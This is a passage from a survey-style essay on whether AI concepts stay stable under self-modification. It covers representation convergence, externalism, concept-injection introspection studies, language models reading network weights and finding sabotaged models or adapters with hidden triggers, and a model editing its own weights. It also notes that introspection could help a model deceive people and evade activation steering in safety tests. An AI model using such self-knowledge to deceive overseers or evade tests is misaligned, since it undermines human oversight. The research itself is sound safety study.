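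They suggested three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved a result about networks that learn to tell things that occur together from random pairs. With enough data, such a network gives two things a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

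where P(a, b) is the chance that they occur together. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the pictures would occur together exactly as often as the descriptions, and both networks would learn the same similarities. Colours provide some real support, since models that learned only from text arrange colour words much as people perceive colours. But many ideas have no picture. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech".

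### What later tests found

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two sources of error. Some measures give higher scores to networks with more numbers in each layer, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only similarity higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled scores.

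After this correction, the correlation between language models' ability and one widely used measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised theory of Huh and colleagues implies that the distances should match too.

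You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links the networks shared. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for chance. The trend mostly flattened when the researchers counted only links of nearly equal length.

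A collection of 1,024 pictures is also an easy test. If it contains only two cars, both networks will probably make them neighbours. In a larger collection, the image network may match a car with another in the same pose, while the language network matches it with another of the same model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score between images and text for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between images and text stayed steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of the items. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the close neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues found may be broad categories.

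More detailed captions narrowed the gap, but the gains stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Gideoni and colleagues argue that no simple linear conversion can match the two kinds of representation, and that larger models will not fix the mismatch because it comes from the data.

Image and language networks therefore seem to share broad categories, but close agreement occurs mainly among networks that learn from the same kind of data. This is mildly reassuring about an AI that learned from human text and photographs, but it is weaker evidence about one that learned from its own experiments or, like the game-playing program AlphaZero, by playing against itself. Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. An AI that modifies itself might not try to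 keep its reasoning humanlike.

### Meanings that depend on the outside world

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had the same thoughts and habits whenever they said "water". (Putnam set aside the fact that human bodies are mostly water.) Putnam held that the first man was still talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ, so the reference of a word depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. It also depends on other speakers. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because experts could tell them apart.

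This view is called semantic externalism. It explains how Lavoisier could be wrong about acidity and still be talking about oxygen.

In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, the philosopher Herman Cappelen concludes that speakers have very little control over what their words mean. Meaning depends partly on how people first introduced a word, which nobody can change and is often impossible to find out. It also depends on billions of uses over long periods. Even someone who knew all these facts would not know how they combine to produce a meaning. In Cappelen's most extreme example, a speaker learns the name "Nancy" and assumes it refers to a person, but it refers to a mathematical object. The speaker's beliefs about Nancy are false, but they are still about that object.

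In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever use externalism to explain how humans and AI systems could understand each other, though they think existing theories of meaning are too centred on humans. If externalism holds for AI, self-modification does not by itself change what a system's words refer to, because editing a network's weights does not change the history of those words, the way other speakers use them, or the things themselves.

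But stable reference does not guarantee stable behaviour. Suppose an AI that steers ships has orders to avoid whales, and after a self-edit it applies "whale" only to animals at the surface. An externalist can say that the AI's word still refers to all whales, so its report of "no whales nearby" is false when one is underwater. This helps its supervisors, who can correct the AI knowing that they are both talking about the same animals. But the ship may still hit a whale, because the AI now sorts animals differently. That is a conceptual change even if the word's reference has stayed the same.

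*Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023) reports that critics have made a similar complaint about human language. Jennifer Nado imagines a god of semantics who reveals that "marriage" can refer only to a union of a man and a woman. Campaigners for same-sex marriage would carry on, because they want to change how people classify couples. Koch argues that groups can change a word's meaning by using it differently for long enough. One human speaker contributes almost nothing to the total use of a word, but an AI that runs as millions of copies might contribute a great deal.

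Reference may also be less secure for some words than for others. Sawyer's *The role of concepts in fixing language* distinguishes a speaker's relation to other speakers from their relation to things in the world. An AI that stopped deferring to people would weaken the first relation but might keep the second. Its word "water" would probably still refer to water, but the reference of "consent" would be less secure, because consent is not a substance it could keep sampling.

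The argument assumes that the AI's words had human meanings to begin with, but Cappelen and Dever (2024) warn in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that they may not have. When a credit-rating system prints "Lucie is high risk", for example, the sentence might mean something other than what an English speaker would mean by it. If so, externalism would give people no reason to expect the words to have the meaning they wanted.

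### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Roden used Davidson's work to argue that people could not understand a hyperplastic agent. But Davidson himself argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes no sense.

Davidson took a conceptual scheme to go with a language, so to say that certain beings have a scheme entirely different from ours is to say that none of their language can be translated into ours. But then it is unclear why anyone should think they have a language. To treat their noises as speech, an observer has to work out what they believe and mean, as the linguist did with "Gavagai!", and that is already translation. Davidson also rejected the reply that their sentences could be true but untranslatable, because he thought we cannot understand truth in a language independently of translation. If only part of the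 language resists translation, the observer can identify that part only against a background of agreement. Even then, there may be nothing that settles whether the beings have different concepts or different beliefs.

The argument infers what could exist from what people could recognise. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that a community of people who never developed beyond a mental age of nine could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that nobody could have concepts they could not understand.

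Cappelen and Dever add two objections that apply to AI in particular. Interpretation might show that a system is sorting things intelligently without finding any human category that matches. They imagine an AI that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in a town are dying younger. It identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as signs of a single cause that fits no existing idea of a disease or a parasite. Interpretation might also be impossible, because it works by attributing beliefs and desires, and an AI might have neither.

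The larger difficulty for safety is that Davidson ruled out only a total failure of translation. The hospital AI and its engineers could translate nearly all of each other's statements and still disagree about whether a patient on a ventilator was alive. Where translation fails, Cappelen and Dever suggest using the closest human concept and accepting some loss, or learning the AI's concept and adding a word for it. Both would take time, and a self-modifying AI might change the concept again before people learned it.

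### From trees to harm

Arguments that work for concepts like trees and chairs may not work for moral concepts like harm. Trees come close to meeting Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, since either the trunk or the leaves alone can show that a tree is there. Moral concepts often don't meet these conditions. For example, a theft and a loan can look the same in every photograph, because the difference lies in what the owner agreed to.

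Models learn a good deal about human morality from text. Several studies use moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into a few groups such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations separated these groups in a way that matched human judgments. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found a similar structure in two different network designs. It also examined how models represent dilemmas in which two moral concerns conflict. The representation of each dilemma overlapped more with those of the two concerns involved than with those of mismatched pairs, but about 88 per cent of it lay outside them. Someone who had found a model's representations of care and loyalty would therefore still know little about how it represents a choice between them.

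Moral judgments also vary across languages more than these shared structures might suggest. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested models on moral dilemmas in several languages. The moral concerns that predicted a model's verdicts changed from one language to another, and the study found little sign of a common set of values behind the verdicts. Translation could not explain the differences, because the tests included a set of dilemmas that people had judged separately in each language.

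Even if an AI's concept of harm matched the human one perfectly, that would not make the AI avoid harm. A con artist, for example, needs an accurate idea of trust to pick the right victims, but he uses it to exploit them.

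## How well AI systems can read their own internals

Several of the arguments so far depend on how well an AI can read its own internals. Yudkowsky's seed AI would need to read them to revise its concepts, and the realistic agents described by Everitt and colleagues would need to read them to predict the effects of modifying themselves.

An AI might read its activations, which could show what it is processing, or its weights, which hold what it has learned. Researchers have tested language models on both, though nearly all the tests of weight reading used a separate, much smaller network.

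### Telling introspection from a good guess

A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about inner life, so it can write convincingly about its "thoughts" whether or not it has any access to its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, therefore set four conditions that a model's report about itself must meet to count as introspection:

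- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer fails this condition if it says so only because training taught it the phrase.
- Internality: the state affects the report by a route inside the network. A model that has just written three paragraphs about whales could work out from the text that whales are on its mind.
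- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it says so. Suppose researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then simply produce the word that the stimulation has made most likely.

Lindsey's experiments address the first three conditions directly. They offer only indirect evidence on the fourth, as he acknowledges.

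### Adding a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's method, concept injection, starts by finding the pattern of activations for a concept. For text in capital letters, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference is a list of numbers, v. In a new conversation, he added v to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

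where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers might have planted a thought and asked whether the model noticed one. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check the answer.

When Lindsey added the capitals pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. Without the pattern, the model reported nothing unusual. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey chose a suitable layer and strength for the injection, and other models succeeded less often.

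The successes are hard to explain as Opus 4.1 inferring the injection from its own output, because it reported the injection before it had written anything about shouting. The question also called for a yes or no answer. A pattern for shouting should make words about shouting more likely, but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more likely.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" pattern into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. It apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say something. This self-knowledge is useful, but anyone who can alter those activations can give the model a false idea of its intentions.

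### The circuit behind the reports

A 2026 study traced how detection works inside the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts, mainly on Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. Its explanation has four steps:

1. By default, a set of "gate" features in the later layers pushes the answer towards "No".
2. Injecting a concept at layer 37 activates "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after it. Different concepts activate different carriers.
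3. The carriers suppress the gates, so "No" becomes less likely and the model reports an injection.
4. Largely separate machinery in later layers supplies the name of the concept.

A simpler explanation would be that some concepts push the model towards agreeing with whatever it is told. The researchers looked for a single direction that could account for this. Swapping activations along the best candidate reduced detection of the easier concepts from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent, but swapping everything except that direction reduced it nearly as much, to 44.4 per cent. They also added the difference between two easily detected concepts, then its opposite. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both additions triggered detection. A single direction that promotes "yes" couldn't produce that result, since its opposite should promote "no".

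The circuit responds to many kinds of disturbance, but this doesn't give the model information about how it holds a concept or where that concept's boundaries lie. The study also found that the detectable concepts tended to be easier to put into words. If this holds more widely, a model may be worst at reporting new concepts that have no name yet, which matter most here.

The ability to detect injections appears during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the better answers alone did not produce it.

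Assistant training also seems to teach models to deny having inner states. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

### From 0.3 to 39.9 per cent with a different prompt

Whether a model shows this ability can also depend on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. A language model stores numbers it has computed for earlier words and reuses them when it processes later ones, so the injection could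 still affect the answer. The text of the first part was fixed in advance, so the model could not infer the answer from unusual wording.

When the researchers asked a plain question, the injection barely changed the model's probability of answering "yes". They then added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier activations and summarised Lindsey's findings. With this document, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 per cent. The table shows this result alongside those for Gemma.

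| Model and condition | Says yes after an injection | Says yes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma before assistant training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma after assistant training | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma with refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen with a plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen with the explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The document hardly affected the right-hand column, so it did more than make Qwen agreeable. Injection also barely changed answers to plain factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Random noise of the same size as a concept had almost no effect.

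Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model which of nine concepts they had injected. They read the answer from a layer near the end of the network, because the signal weakens in the last two or three layers. In the best of 24 prompting conditions, the model identified programming 99.9 per cent and death 89 per cent of the time, but it never identified cats or bread. Its answers carried 1.66 bits of information out of a possible 3.17, roughly enough to narrow nine possibilities to three.

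In one control, injection shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, it shifted these answers more than the answers about introspection, so some of the effect may come from general uncertainty. The prompt's influence was also hard to predict. On the larger Llama-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is worse than chance.

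Some prompts told Qwen that researchers had retrained its weights, when they had only altered its activations. Qwen performed about as well with these prompts as with correct ones, so it apparently could not tell which kind of change the researchers had made.

### Where the reports are made up

Even a correct report may contain invented details. Opus 4.1 described the injected capitals pattern as overly intense and said it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected an injection and named the right concept. The model may have embellished the rest, and the wording of the prompt probably encouraged this. He also notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations.

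Gemma falsely reported injections more often when the prompt described them as "on the tip of your tongue" or asked for a story about an AI reporting its internal state. Developers who ask a system whether it has changed therefore need to check its reports in trials where they know the answer, including trials where nothing has changed.

Lindsey observes that accurate introspection could make a model's explanations more trustworthy but might also help the model deceive people. Some researchers propose steering a model's activations during safety tests to keep it from behaving differently when it recognises a test. This method would work less well on a model that could detect the steering.

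### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

An AI that wanted to change one of its concepts deliberately would also need to understand its weights. In November 2026 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that a general-purpose model could read the weights of small networks. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as plain text. Astra had no tools and could not run the network, but it named the game as Breakout with 99 per cent confidence. (The group also had Astra write and repair networks, which is a separate ability.)

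*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute in London that repeated the test. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 runs. Both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models were getting information from them. The ability had appeared quickly, since Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks, whatever game they played.

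Most of that information comes from the input layer. The games take place on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with a separate input for each of five kinds of information in each cell, such as the player or an obstacle. That makes 500 inputs, and each connects to 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights lead directly from a known place on the board. The prompt even labelled the kinds of object. Anyone can measure how much the network responds to one input by combining its 32 weights:

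strength = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

These strengths form a map of the game when plotted on the grid. Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is easy to recognise. The map forms because training never adjusts the weights from a cell where nothing of that kind appeared, so they stay close to their small starting values. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) produced such maps with three lines of code and argued that a capable human researcher could name most of the games from them. He was impressed by Astra's mental arithmetic but did not consider it superhuman AI research.

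### Layouts without rules

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that were not in the original test. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In the second game, a falling asteroid tries to hit a spaceship that fires at it. Astra described the asteroid's path down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row. It did not identify the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger all three times.

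The third game was a shooter in which the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In only one of three runs, Astra noticed that these actions had strong weights but never moved the player, inferred that they must do something else, and correctly suggested shooting.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Some were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out from the weights alone which outputs belonged together, and identified the dataset as CIFAR-10. Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions. Claude still grouped the outputs correctly, but it named them according to the usual order, so it labelled the aeroplane output as a bird. Claude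 also wrongly concluded that a network trained on satellite photographs, which was 99.57 per cent accurate, classified animals.

Ahmed ran most of the tests once, on one model. Still, the errors suggest a danger for an AI that reads its own internals after its concepts have changed. It might correctly find that a group of outputs belongs together, but then give the group its old name.

### Finding tampering without finding what it does

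Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a sabotaged language model. They trained pairs of models with 190 million weights each and sabotaged one model in each pair to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could open the weight files but not run code. In other tests, it compared two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. The last column gives the chance of doing at least as well by guessing, assuming the runs are independent.

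| What Astra had to pick out | Correct | Chance by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model sabotaged throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model sabotaged by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Astra never found the keyword or described the harmful behaviour. In the easiest test, it noticed that training had altered the weights for some rarely used symbols and took those symbols for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. It did worse when the sabotage came from a little extra training, which spreads small changes across all the weights. A developer checking what further training had done to a system would face the same difficulty.

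### What the critics said

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that Takehi and colleagues used one description for two different abilities, reading raw weights directly and writing code to analyze them. Only three of their experiments had Astra read raw weights without code, and the largest of those networks had 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra wrote Python programs to do the analysis. Even with Python, it could not tell from the weights which of two models flattered its users, though it could after seeing how each model distributed its attention over some texts.

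Goworek and colleagues cite the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who saw "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky" in the work. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praised Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs but pointed out that some of their claims rest on three or four correct answers. The danger of small samples soon became clear when Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reported that a much smaller model could name the games. Goworek and colleagues then found that this model was right in 50 of 132 runs.

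Honnibal's distinction matters less for judging the risk than for judging the original claim, because an AI that studied itself would use whatever tools it had. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) let Astra write its own analysis programs and run each small network up to 50 times. Astra passed all 448 tests in which the weights alone determined the answer, such as finding the largest output a network can produce. It passed only 65 of the 126 reading tasks that depended on how a network would treat real data Astra had not seen. A later version, Astra 6.2, did much better on the hardest tasks.

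Most questions about a network's concepts are among the harder ones to answer. For example, whether its concept of a whale includes narwhals depends on how it responds to pictures of narwhals, so a reader needs those pictures as well as the weights.

Predicting the result of an edit is even harder. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that leading models could read small networks but could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. The realistic agents in the goal-preservation argument would need to predict edits better than these models did.

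### From small networks to a model's own weights

All these networks are far smaller than the models that read them. A language model with 100 billion weights would be nearly six million times the size of the Breakout network. Its input layer would also be less useful for interpreting the network, because it receives words rather than labelled squares on a board, and much of the model's knowledge depends on many layers working together.

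Size may be less of an obstacle when an AI has designed the network itself. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra and Opus 5.5 a Breakout network that Astra had written, in which only 815 of 20,486 weights were nonzero. Each model translated it into an ordinary program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. An AI that moved part of its reasoning into networks like this could read that part well. But the method works only for tasks that a short list of rules can solve, and people generally train networks for tasks where nobody knows such rules.

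*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) reports the closest experiment to a model reading its own weights. The researchers trained an adapter on many examples of weight changes labelled with their effects. When they attach the adapter to a model that has had further training, the model can describe how that training changed it. In small tests, models accurately reported hidden behaviours and summarised new knowledge. The method could help people monitor a changing AI, but it covers only the latest change, and the researchers had to supply the labelled examples.

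### Does self-modification need a complete self-description?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that an AI must pass a threshold of self-knowledge before it can keep improving itself. They begin with a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann considered in the late 1940s. Living things reproduce without getting simpler, but it seems that a machine that builds other machines must be more complicated than its products, which would make each generation simpler than the last.

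Von Neumann's solution was to give the machine a blueprint of itself and have it use the blueprint twice. The machine first copies the blueprint without interpreting it, then follows one copy as instructions to build a new machine, and finally attaches the other copy to the result. A sentence can do something similar:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

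Anyone who follows the instruction produces the whole line again. The words serve once as an instruction and once as material to copy.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene generalises the trick. Let f be any computable procedure that takes a program and always returns another program. Then some program e satisfies

running e has the same effect as running f(e)

A program can be written to simulate itself for a set number of steps. Zhang and colleagues add one procedure that scores the simulation and another that rewrites the code based on that score, so the program inspects and modifies itself. They conjecture that a system can sustain repeated self-modification only if it starts with this kind of structure. In their view, current language models show only "quasi-introspection", because there is no evidence that the models have complete access to themselves.

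Kleene's theorem proves that such programs exist, but it doesn't prove that every self-improving system must be one. Evolution is a counterexample. Animals carry a description of themselves in their DNA, but they gained new abilities over many generations through random changes and natural selection, without any animal having to simulate itself first. An AI could also make random edits to copies of itself and keep whichever copy scored best. Or it could start an ordinary training run on its own weights, which adjusts billions of them without anyone knowing what each one does.

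Zhang and colleagues have a narrower result that avoids this objection. They conclude that a finite, self-contained program that can direct changes to every part of itself must contain a working part and a description from which to generate that part. Real AI systems are not self-contained, because they depend on outside computers, data and tests. They could also do a great deal, or cause serious harm, by changing only some of their parts.

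In this argument, "description" can mean either a copy of an AI's weights and code or an understanding of its concepts. Zhang and colleagues say that the description need not be a literal copy of every weight. But a literal copy would be enough, and an AI that can read its own weight file and code already has one. It could simulate itself by running a duplicate. So an AI might meet the formal requirement as soon as someone let it read those files, even if it knew nothing about which weights hold its concept of a whale. Understanding its concepts would help it choose its edits well, but the theorem does not require that.

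Simulation also shows only what happens within T steps. Tětek and colleagues described an agent that works well for 44 steps and then stops doing anything useful, so it would have passed a 40-step simulation.

### How people compare

Models that misdescribe their own calculations make a kind of mistake that people make too. People cannot observe their own neurons, as Yudkowsky noted, and they often misjudge why they did something. In one experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but almost all of them denied that its position had affected their choice.

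People are probably much more reliable than Opus 4.1 at reporting what they are thinking about, though nobody can run quite the same test on them. But an AI with access to its own weights and enough computing power might have a different advantage over people. It could run Lindsey's experiment on a thousand copies of itself and learn things about its concepts that it could not report by introspection.

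## How far AI systems can rewrite themselves, and how fast

An AI can change itself without understanding itself well, because it can try a change and keep it if the results improve. Researchers have observed changes that took anywhere from seconds to months. In each case, a higher score is easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether the system categorizes things differently afterwards.

### Within a conversation

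Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), tested whether a language model would give familiar words new roles if a text used them in a new way. They placed common, unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They moved around the grid at random, one square at a time, and listed each word they landed on. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only this list, with no mention of the grid, and had to predict the next word.

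To see how the model represented the words, they averaged its activations for each word over the latest 50 words of the text. They then measured how far apart the grid neighbours were:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all neighbouring pairs

where hᵢ is the average list of activations for word i. This quantity is called the Dirichlet energy. Suppose four words stand in a row, apple–car–bird–water, and a network represents each by a single number. If the numbers are 0, 3, 1 and 2, the energy is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. If they are 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is only 3. The energy would also be low if the network represented every word identically, so Park and colleagues checked that the words stayed distinct.

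The energy fell as the text grew longer and reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. When the researchers plotted the representations along the two directions in which they varied most, the words formed a recognisable grid. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring in a late layer. These changes happen in the seconds a model needs to read a text, and they disappear when the conversation ends.

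Old meanings were harder to displace when the words already had an order. Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual Monday-to-Sunday order continued to dominate the model's representations, and the new order appeared only in weaker directions. The model still learned to predict the scrambled sequence.

The predictions may not depend on the map. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* shows that a simple copying rule is enough to make them. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the rule predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Only neighbours on the grid ever follow each other, so the rule always predicts a valid next word. Disabling the parts of the network that carry out this rule made its predictions substantially worse. The map itself could form because the network blends each word's representation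 with that of the word before it, which would draw neighbours together even if nothing later used their positions.

### Maps that the models could not use

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use such maps for anything else. The paper calls a representation "inert" if it is present in the activations but does not affect the model's answer.

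The researchers gave four open models the same kind of random walk. When a model had to continue the walk directly, it reliably chose a neighbouring word. When the walk came in a user's message and the model had to name the next word in its reply, it often failed, although its activations contained an equally good map. In a harder task, the researchers followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models got about 40 per cent right on the smaller grid and generally did worse on the larger one. Some of these models scored above 75 per cent when the prompt listed every word's coordinates.

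Lepori and colleagues also tested reasoning models from 2025, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. These did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two of them, both versions of Google's Gemini, solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so they could apply the rule but lacked a usable map. Newer models may well do better.

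Most of these maps therefore fall short of being concepts, because the models made so little use of them. The models did much better when someone described the new arrangement in words. A model can use the word "blick" as soon as a user defines it, but it may make little use of a pattern it has to discover in the text.

### Rewriting weights in a few hours

In November 2026 Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, reported that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, had improved itself by editing its weights without any training. Each session lasted about three hours and went as follows:

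1. The model answered 256 practice problems in mathematics. It then received its graded answers and a count of those it had never finished.
2. At each turn it wrote a short rationale and took one action. It could run code that read or replaced weights, examine its activations on texts of its choice, or have the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems.
3. It could run its own network 20 times and run code 200 times. The software blocked every standard method of training.
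4. Before it submitted an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not see. The model looked at the result and decided whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

The model that did the editing kept its original weights throughout, and its edits applied only to a copy.

An earlier session, which lacked the final check, shows how the model reasoned. It had a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, and it ran out on 80.5 per cent of the problems. But 96 per cent of the answers it did finish were correct, so it concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it took too long to stop. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and found the largest differences in the late layers. It edited those layers, and its tests showed that the edits mostly made things worse. It then tried layer 8, where it averaged the activations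 for 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the direction u from one average to the other. It changed two of that layer's weight matrices by the rule

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

which multiplies whatever the matrix writes along u by 1 − α and leaves everything else alone. With α at 0.05, the signal along that direction shrank by 5 per cent. All three of the model's tests favoured this edit. On 490 new problems it raised accuracy from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

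Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions that included the final check. In three, the model found no edit worth keeping, and in two it withdrew its edit after the check. In the other three it submitted edits, which raised accuracy on the 490 problems by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The first gain could easily be due to chance. The second edit used the same rule as before in layer 63, but with α at 5, which reversed the signal along one direction and made it four times as strong. The best edit, which was simpler, added 0.5 to a setting in 48 layers that controls how quickly earlier information fades.

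Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the rise does not show that the system was building on its own improvements. Three unrelated edits would appear in ascending order of accuracy by chance one time in six.

### Where the 6.6 points came from

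The original model often failed to end its answers. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit, which was 16,384 tokens in the final evaluation. Any unfinished answer counted as wrong. The last column of the table divides the share of correct answers by the share of finished ones.

| Version of the model | Unfinished answers | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
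|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| After the 4.0-point edit | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| After the 6.6-point edit | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

Accuracy on finished answers hardly changed, so essentially the whole gain came from finishing more often. Only 5.6 per cent of the original model's answers ended in a strict loop, and fixing all of them could not have added 6.6 points. The rest of the improvement must have come from answers that ran on without literally repeating themselves.

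The edits are real improvements to the model, which found them by analyzing its own activations, but nothing suggests that it now sorts numbers, problems or proofs differently. Similarly, a student who learns to stop rechecking her work and write down the answer may get a better mark without learning any mathematics.

Edits that one model makes to another show the same pattern. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit two smaller Qwen models. Astra changed only 1,023 values in a model with 0.8 billion weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 8.35 to 37.80 per cent. Two more attempts on the same model gained less, 27.30 and 5.00 points, although one changed nearly two million values and the other about a million. The mathematics edit also helped the model solve science problems and follow instructions, as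 one would expect if it repaired a general fault.

That small model was already known for getting stuck in loops. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic, Curtis Pyke, who found that an earlier gain of this kind shrank sharply when he changed how the model chose its words. A model with 9 billion weights already scored 97.7 per cent on the same mathematics test, so Astra had little to repair. One edit raised the score by almost 30 points on the problems Astra used for development but lowered it by 0.35 points on new ones. In six of the 16 searches by Hu and colleagues, Astra kept the original weights.

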